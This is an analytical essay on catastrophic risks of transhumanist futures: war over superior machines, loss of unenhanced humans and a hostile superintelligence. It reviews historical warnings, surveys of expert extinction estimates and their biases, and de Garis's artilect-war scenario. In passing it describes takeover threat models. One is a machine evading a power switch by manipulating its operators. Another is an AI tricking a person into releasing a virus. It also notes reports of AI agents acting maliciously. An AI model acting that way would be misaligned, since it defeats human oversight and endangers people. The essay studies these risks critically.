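# Catastrophic risks of transhumanist futures: war, the end of humanity through hybridisation, and a malevolent superintelligence

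## What are transhumanist futures, and who warned of catastrophe?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. Its supporters hope for much longer lives, better health and greater intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, and he expected the result still to be human. Self-described transhumanists began meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1980s. In 1990 the philosopher Max More went further than Huxley, describing transhumanism as a class of philosophies that guide people towards a "posthuman condition". In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+.

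A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. This includes a distant descendant with rewritten genes, a person whose brain works together with a computer, and a machine with no human ancestor. Unenhanced humans are people without heritable genetic enhancement or machine additions to the brain, which at present means nearly everybody. A transhumanist future is one in which posthumans exist, whether or not unenhanced humans still live beside them.

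Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Older texts use "ultraintelligent machine" or "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for roughly the same thing.

The singularity is a supposed period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast for humans to predict or steer. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word for accelerating progress in general. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it the narrower sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and wrote that once it exists, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Other writers use the word for the mechanism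 that might bring about such a period. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "singularity" as a later name for the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which speeds up further improvement.

### Three technical routes

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biology. The second and third both combine people with machines, so they can be grouped together, leaving three routes. These differ most in what happens to the people already alive.

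With genetic enhancement, parents would choose among embryos by their DNA, or doctors would edit an embryo's DNA, and the change would pass to later descendants. It would not make living adults cleverer, so the gains would come a generation at a time. Enhanced people would still grow up in families and could have children with unenhanced people, unless the genetic alterations became too large.

Joining brains to machines could, in principle, change a person who is already grown. Vinge called the broader programme intelligence amplification and thought it probably easier than pure AI, because nature has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. In 1993 he wrote that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would already be of great use to stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous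 web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new channel to the senses a person already has would be far harder, so he suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain forms in the embryo, starting with animals. This, his most ambitious version, would therefore do nothing for adults either. The endpoint of this route is copying a whole mind into a computer, after which no biological brain remains.

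AI with no human part leaves existing people as they are and adds a separate intelligence alongside them. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. Speed alone does not produce the strong form, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life might never reach a single human insight. Vinge added that results in AI often help the work on interfaces, and vice versa.

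### The warnings and their authors

Fear of superior machines is older than computers. Samuel Butler proposed in 1863 that people destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, and Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the forum Less Wrong, includes both passages. Transhumanists and their critics still follow a line of argument that started with I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War.

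Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all such activities would design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. With that condition, Good acknowledged the danger. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that later writers nearly always leave the condition out, though Vinge quoted it in full.

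Good had already seen the danger in 1959, when, according to the timeline lukeprog compiled, he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1970 he explained why a power switch would be a poor safeguard: the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and later replace them with robots. He still favoured building it, which Barrat connects with the Cold War, when Good thought people faced problems too hard to solve unaided. But in a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his 1965 passage should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The note is short and tentative, and competition is its only argument, but it shows that he no longer stood by the most quoted hopeful passage in this literature.

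Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Moravec grants that intelligent machines threaten human existence, because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous competitive advantages, but he wants to go ahead anyway. He argues that a disaster such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it. That culture could survive without human beings. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reports with some alarm that Moravec's later book *Robot* expected machines to squeeze humans out.

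A year after *Mind Children*, Hugo de Garis published *What If AI Succeeds?* in *AI Magazine* (de Garis, 1989). He predicted that the question of which species should be dominant on Earth would probably rule the politics of the twenty-first century, and he asked for a world conference on it. In a blunter essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), he warned that artilects might exterminate humans as pests, and that before then people might fight a war over whether to build them, with billions dead. He called the machines godlike because he calculated that an asteroid-sized object storing one bit on each atom could perform about 10^55 bit flips a second, against his estimate of 10^16 for a human brain. He conceded that size and speed do not automatically amount to intelligence. He described himself as on both sides, but he also wrote, more openly than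 most writers in this field, that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than the loss of the human species.

In a paper for a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not before 2000. Vinge named physical extinction as one possibility, but did not think it the most frightening. He asked readers to consider how people treat animals, and imagined human-level minds kept as components inside larger ones. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer path, but came to doubt it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite, and Vinge himself thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

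The best outcome he could ask for was that humans become their own successors and treat those who stay behind kindly. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and once it has grown enough it may have little sympathy for the person it began as. He also thought no one could prevent the change, since every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage and a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Despite his optimism, he wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

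Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop developing the technologies he considered too dangerous. His 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired* grew out of a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had told him that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. A small group with the right knowledge might release such an organism or robot without needing a large factory. He also raised two dangers closer to the transhumanist programme. Genetic engineering might split people into several unequal species, which would undermine the idea of equality on which democracy rests. And people who transferred themselves into machines might lose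 their humanity, since he saw no reason to think a robotic existence would resemble a human one. When he raised this worry with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. He modelled it on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, but admitted that technologies with large commercial uses would be much harder to police. He is the only writer in this line, from Good to Kurzweil, who asked for a halt.

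Kurzweil, by contrast, foresaw near-immortality through union with machines and wanted it. Yet Joy quotes him as giving only "a better than even chance of making it through", a considerable admission from an enthusiast. He held the same position in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. Each book has a chapter on the perils of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, but in both he still wants the work to continue.

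### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom, who co-founded the transhumanist association, supplied the vocabulary most people now use to discuss these dangers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, threatening either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of those outcomes happens. A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition if humanity can eventually recover from it.

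Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value. By including crunches, he treats never becoming posthuman as a disaster in itself, which shows his own transhumanist sympathies. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which humans might be living, though he offered the ranking only as a starting point for discussion. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into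 a calculator, killing the person who asked.

The definition concerns threats to Earth-originating intelligent life and does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) stated that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he saw no reason to suppose that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, he wrote, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable. He added that permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

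Two imaginary futures show what Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe implies. In the first, people alter themselves little by little over some centuries, the last unenhanced human dies peacefully in old age, and the enhanced descendants flourish. Under his definition, this is not an existential catastrophe. In the second, a stable world government permanently forbids enhancement and all further technical progress, and billions of unenhanced people live in comfort until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This may well be an existential catastrophe under his definition. A reader who cares about the human species as such will probably reach the opposite judgement in both cases, and needs a separate name for the loss in the first. Biologists speak of extinction by hybridisation when a distinct population disappears through interbreeding with another, and the phrase can serve, by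 analogy, for the loss of unenhanced humans through mixing or merging.

These writers feared many things, engineered plagues and runaway nanotechnology among them. Three of the scenarios concern superior beings directly:

1. People fight a deadly war over whether to create superior beings, or over who will control them.
2. Unenhanced humans disappear because posthumans or machines replace them, or because they themselves mix with or merge into something else.
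3. A superintelligence of godlike power turns against people and destroys or enslaves them.

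## What do experts concede, and what counts as serious support?

Writers on the singularity often add weight to such scenarios by saying that even experts concede them. "Concede" implies admitting something against one's inclination or interest, so the claim sounds stronger than saying that some researchers are worried. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) combines Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with Bostrom's arguments. It relies on two surveys of AI researchers for the profession's opinion, an older one that Bostrom cited in 2014 and the survey of 2,778 people that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses the second survey, along with a list of individual guesses ranging from 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for the computer scientist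 Yann LeCun. Its references for these figures include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI.

Turchin and Denkenberger are more careful in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They collect several dozen ways AI might end civilisation, many of them from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who warn about AI, but they leave the relative probabilities to future work and do not claim that experts accept the list. All three texts are about AI, so they leave out much of what people fear from enhancement and hybridisation.

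The older survey is also less independent of Bostrom than it looks. Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints the letter they sent, some time before 2014, to the hundred most cited people in the field. They told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. The answers are still the respondents' own, but Bostrom, who made the argument, also helped choose the questions. He and Müller also admitted in the letter that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied.

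### What AI researchers have said

The best-known collective statement is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Many leading AI scientists signed it. They wanted preventing human extinction through AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, as quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic also signed. They had money at stake in building the systems, so "concede" fits them fairly well. But the sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90%.

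A few employees of AI companies have since been more specific. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger. These are striking statements from employees, but they are the views of individuals who chose to speak.

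In October 2023, Grace and colleagues sent a survey to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and at most one of three versions of the question on extinction. All three versions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What might cause this outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
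|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The mean is much higher than the median, or middle answer, because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked about machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. More than half of those who answered another question believed that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research.

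The research organisation AI Impacts, which runs this series of surveys, collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the question and a median of 10%, double the earlier median. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Respondents disagreed on what to do, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic if progress were faster over the next five years and another 34% if it were slower.

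Extinction was not their main worry either. In the same round, 83% said AI that helps spread false information was cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk first when asked an open question about their concerns. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

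About half of the AI researchers who answer such surveys put the chance of a terrible outcome at one in ten or higher, but this does not mean that experts expect one. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that even the survey result means little, because outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, and these experts do not. He notes that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Although this is a good reason to distrust the median as a measurement, it does little to justify dismissing the danger, because we would also expect informed people to disagree widely if nobody knew how to rule it out.

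### How missing answers and wording change the figures

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and about 10% did in the next round. Response bias arises when those who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. Suppose half of the people who replied put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, but only a quarter of those who did not reply would have done so. The share among everyone contacted would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 29%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent response bias by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering each participant $50, and they found no sign of a large effect when they checked for it. This is somewhat reassuring, but no check can fully recover the opinions of people who never answered.

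The effect can be large in an audience that chose to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Self-selection is probably not the only cause of the difference, since the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

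It is hard to tell which way surveys of AI researchers are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so their expertise in building AI systems may not extend to the danger they are estimating.

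Wording is a more serious problem, because two ways of asking about much the same thing can produce different answers, which is called a framing effect. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but in December 2024 they were still 56 years apart.

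The extinction questions contain a subtler example. Extinction through losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the narrower question drew the higher mean and twice the median, as it had in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. The effect of wording can be much larger. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower estimates.

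Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the extinction questions inflates the answers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how robust the method is. The sampling is better than in most surveys of this kind, and asking several versions of a question exposes framing effects. But careful sampling does not help much if respondents have no stable estimate to give.

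Results often change meaning again when people repeat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 14.4% in the table as a mean "extinction risk", omitting both the median of 5% and the words about disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had to correct a similar error in one of its own reports. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report had given 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when experts had actually estimated what share of their fellow panellists would later say that such progress had happened. Another widely quoted figure, from an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years unless safeguards improve. NDTV explains that "catastrophe" there means more than a million deaths or over $100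 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane season can cause losses on that scale.

Individual estimates are even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose figure of 10% to 20% appears in many articles, told an interviewer that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

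### Which dangers the surveys cover

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios, all about AI, deserved over the next thirty years. Their respondents had some knowledge of the risk from a hostile or uncontrolled machine, and their answers on it were mixed. The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. But of eleven traits that leading systems might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not.

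None of these surveys of AI researchers includes a question about hybridisation or about a war between enhanced and unenhanced people. Answers to such questions would be weak evidence anyway, because publishing on machine learning gives a person no special knowledge of heredity or of how wars start. A writer who cites the surveys for all three dangers is therefore treating expertise in AI as expertise in two other subjects.

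The broadest comparison of causes dates from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. For several months, specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and debated their estimates. The median specialist in AI gave 3% for extinction through AI, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For nuclear war the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%, and for an engineered pathogen 1% and 0.01%. Both groups ranked AI first, but the specialists' figures were seven to a hundred times higher, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. About one in twenty answers on AI was above 37%, and about one in twenty was below one in a million, not counting seven people who answered zero. These forecasts are now four years old, and a good record on short-range predictions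 doesn't show that someone can predict the year 2100. The nuclear question also covered war from any cause, so its figures don't isolate the risk of a war over artilects.

Experts have also assessed what present systems can do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Such an assessment is easier to check than a forecast for 2100, but it goes out of date sooner. Axios adds that some AI agents have since acted on their own in malicious ways.

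### Five tests of analytic support

A survey average cannot show whether a scenario is sound, so readers have to judge the reasoning behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) similarly reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and very little about the institutions and infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI would need. They concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are.

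Bareis and colleagues are hardly neutral, since they want attention to move to the harms AI does now, and their search ended in September 2024, before many relevant experiments. They also go too far if they mean that nothing in these scenarios can be tested. Many of the premises behind predictions of human extinction concern things people can observe, even though nobody can observe extinction itself in advance. Five tests rely on this. A large asteroid impact, a danger nearly every scientist takes seriously, is an example of a risk that passes them.

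| Test | What the scenario needs | A large asteroid strike |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | A chain of causes from the present to the disaster | Dust and soot block the sunlight, and crops fail |
| Checkable premises | Claims that somebody could find to be false | Astronomers can count large asteroids and compute their orbits |
| Model or precedent | A formal model with this result, or a comparable event in the past | An impact 66 million years ago, when most dinosaurs died out |
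| Observed evidence | Signs of the mechanism at work in the world or in experiments | Craters, and smaller objects that still hit the Earth |
| Survival of criticism | Good answers to the best objections | The impact theory held up against geologists who blamed volcanoes |

Analytic support is the degree to which a scenario passes these tests, not how probable it is. The asteroid scenario has excellent support, but impacts of that size are tens of millions of years apart, so there is almost no chance of one this century. A scenario that fails several tests may still come true, though nobody yet has good grounds for expecting it.

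Some scenarios only appear to do well on the five tests. Some of these extend a trend far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. Others depend on a definition. For example, if "human" excludes everybody with an edited genome, then universal gene editing ends humanity even if every person alive is healthy and has grandchildren. Expert opinion is not one of the tests, so a probability estimate given without reasons does not help a scenario pass, though a specialist's reasons may.

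### Why every step has to hold

A stated mechanism usually has several steps, and the scenario can fail at any of them. Scripps News describes one in which a superintelligent system kills everyone with an artificial plague. The system must design a suitable virus, obtain a laboratory or trick somebody who has one, get the virus made correctly, spread it across the world, and leave no survivors. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking a person into building and releasing the virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt to make the virus would more likely fail, because temperature, order and environment all have to be right.

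Suppose that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all of them do is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Each step is more likely than not, and the whole story is unlikely. People tend to feel the opposite, because detail makes a story vivid, and the higher answers to the question about losing control of AI may be a case of this. The result is also sensitive to small errors. With 60% at each step the total falls to 8%, and with 80% it rises to 33%.

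The arithmetic can also understate a risk, because a sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. The steps may also depend on one another. For example, a system able to design the virus would probably be better than most at finding a laboratory. If the first step has a 70% chance, but success there raises each of the four later steps to 90%, the total is 46%. Joseph Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimate of the risk from AI therefore makes each premise conditional on the ones before it.

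There may also be more than one route to the same disaster, as Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue suggests and a RAND study of possible routes to extinction assumes. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 43%. But the routes are rarely independent. If they all require a machine that would use its power against people, and the chance of such a machine is 70%, the total can't exceed 70% however many routes there are.

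## Would people go to war over building superior machines?

People might fight over superior machines before anyone has built one. De Garis warned in 2001 of such a war, in which billions would die. *The Artilect War*, his 2008 conference paper, set out step by step how it might happen. He compared the question of whether to build artilects with that of who should own capital, which he thought had dominated world politics in the previous two centuries. He had a stake in the choice, since he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain.

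### The three camps

De Garis thought humanity would split into Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs. Cosmists want to build artilects. The most fervent would treat this as a scientist's religion, with humans as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. Cosmism would also have backers who didn't share that faith. De Garis expected artificial brains to become the world's largest industry, which would be hard to shut down, and he thought the American and Chinese defence ministries could not risk letting each other get ahead.

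In de Garis's scenario, Terrans, named after the Earth, oppose building artilects mainly because they fear the machines would exterminate humanity. They also dread seeing their own children become something alien, and they think machines bred by simulated evolution would be too complex for anyone to predict. They believe the Cosmists, who want to build them, are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The Terrans conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of human beings.

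Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them argue that this would remove the conflict, because everybody could do the same and no one would be left to exterminate. Kurzweil, who debated de Garis in a BBC programme, similarly hopes that humans will merge with machines. De Garis thought Cyborgs would make matters worse. The added hardware would soon do far more computing than the brain, so Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and they would grow more alarmed as they met more of them every day.

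### From debate to first strike

The escalation starts with household robots that get cleverer every year. People begin to ask whether anyone should limit machine intelligence, they form political parties around their answers, and the debate becomes more heated. Once alarm turns into panic, assassins kill the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and arsonists and saboteurs attack robot factories.

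The Terrans then have to strike while their enemies are still human, because they will lose any fight once artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist. De Garis imagined them seizing control of a world government, which he thought likely to exist by the middle of the century, and starting a global purge. But the Cosmists have read the same arguments and armed themselves, so they hit back at once.

The deadline is the strongest part of the argument. It follows the logic of preventive war, in which one side attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such a war could begin without either side being cruel or irrational. Even if the Cosmists sincerely promised that the machines would leave people alone, their promise would not bind the machines.

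The world government is much harder to accept. De Garis argued that nobody can stop the research because China and the United States are rivals, but he also assumed a single government for the Terrans to capture. He did not explain how the rivals would come under one government within a few decades. The Terrans would also have trouble acting together before the deadline, because if machines improve a little every year, they would disagree about which year was the last safe one.

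### Would billions die?

De Garis got the death toll by extending a graph of war deaths to the late twenty-first century. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second World War at 50 to 100 million. His figures for the world wars are close to most historians' estimates, but his figure for the Napoleonic Wars is too low, since estimates that include civilians usually run from about 3 to 6 million. He also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864.

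These choices greatly affect the projected death toll. The table gives the toll for a war in 2080 if deaths in the largest wars grow by a constant percentage each year, as they seem to on his curve.

| First war on the curve | Last war on the curve | Projected deaths in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | Second World War, 50 million | 2.9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | Second World War, 100 million | 11.9 billion |
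| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million | Second World War, 70 million | 1.1 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 25 million | Second World War, 70 million | 0.4 billion |

The figure in the second row exceeds the number of people likely to be alive in 2080, and the figure in the last row is below a billion. None of these figures takes artilects into account. De Garis also ended the curve in 1945, although he was writing more than sixty years later and no war after 1945 had killed more than several million people.

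Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, counted wars of every size from the early nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and found that wars with ten times as many deaths were roughly three times rarer. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous wars account for much of all deaths. Two huge wars within thirty years can therefore occur by chance, without any upward trend, so researchers who study the size of wars do not extrapolate from the largest ones.

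Later work supports him. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined two thousand years of conflicts, adjusted the death tolls for world population, and found no trend. They also warned that the average of past wars understates the danger, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the popular belief that war is in decline and found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they had started.

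The computer scientist Aaron Clauset went furthest towards answering de Garis's question. In 2018 he fitted a distribution to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The chance that a war reaches at least x battle deaths falls roughly in proportion to

x^(−0.53).

A billion battle deaths would be about sixty times the Second World War's toll of about 17 million. Since 60^0.53 is about 9, a war that deadly should be about nine times rarer than one on the scale of the Second World War. Clauset estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for such a war, which implies a chance of about 4% by 2100. If civilians are counted too, and die in the same proportion as in the Second World War, the chance of a war that kills a billion people in total roughly doubles.

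That probability is alarmingly high for a catastrophe of this size, but it covers wars between states over any issue and extrapolates far beyond any war on record. A war could kill billions of people, as de Garis said, but he was wrong to call that the characteristic size of a major war late in this century, because most wars are small even in a heavy-tailed distribution.

The Taiping Rebellion weakens his curve but supports another part of his case by showing that tens of millions can die in a civil war in which a new faith plays a large part. Its leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and his followers fought to establish a heavenly kingdom. But the Taiping also had armies and a capital city, and the dynasty they fought was failing.

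### Is the public evenly divided?

De Garis usually ended his lectures with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. The result was generally between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against, and he thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. However, his audiences had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, so their votes are weak evidence of what other people think.

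Americans lean clearly towards caution in representative polls. In autumn 2025, 64% of 2,000 American adults polled wanted superhuman AI either held back until it is proven safe or never built. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned that poll. A year later, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study with the question closest to de Garis's. Over half of the voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent systems, which may not be far outside the range de Garis found.

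A majority of this size does not refute him. Political scientists who study polarisation have a formula that supports part of his intuition. For two groups, with a share p of the population in one of them, the index that José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol use in their work on civil war reduces to

4p(1 − p).

This measure of polarisation reaches its maximum of 1 when the two groups are equal in size. It is 0.96 at 60 to 40 and 0.92 at 64 to 36. It becomes small only when one group is much smaller than the other, falling to 0.36 at 90 to 10. By this measure, a country where two thirds of people oppose superintelligence is almost as polarised as one of de Garis's lecture audiences.

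But the index was made for ethnic and religious groups, whose members know which side they are on. Opinions on AI are much less settled. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival. In a poll that asked about degrees of risk, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs. In September 2026, most respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted development slowed rather than stopped. Terrans who only want AI to arrive more slowly are unlikely to be ready to kill for that.

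The division doesn't match the main political parties well either. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so each party has people on both sides. The supposed Cosmists are divided too. The Los Angeles Times notes that even some leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models want to slow down.

These polls cover only one country, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of people in China thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. If the world split into Cosmists and Terrans, the two sides might be different countries rather than factions within each country.

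### Attacks on AI companies and their supporters

De Garis expected attacks on the heads of AI companies, and at least one has now happened. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set the gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at the company's headquarters. He had brought kerosene and allegedly told security staff that he meant to burn the building down and kill those inside. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian press report, adds that he carried a document called *Your Last Warning*, which listed names and addresses and advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty.

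His stated beliefs resemble those of a Terran. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack he had told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. He had also asked on a server run by the protest group Stop AI whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The moderators told him he would be banned, and he did not come back, according to the group's co-founder in *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* (The Straits Times).

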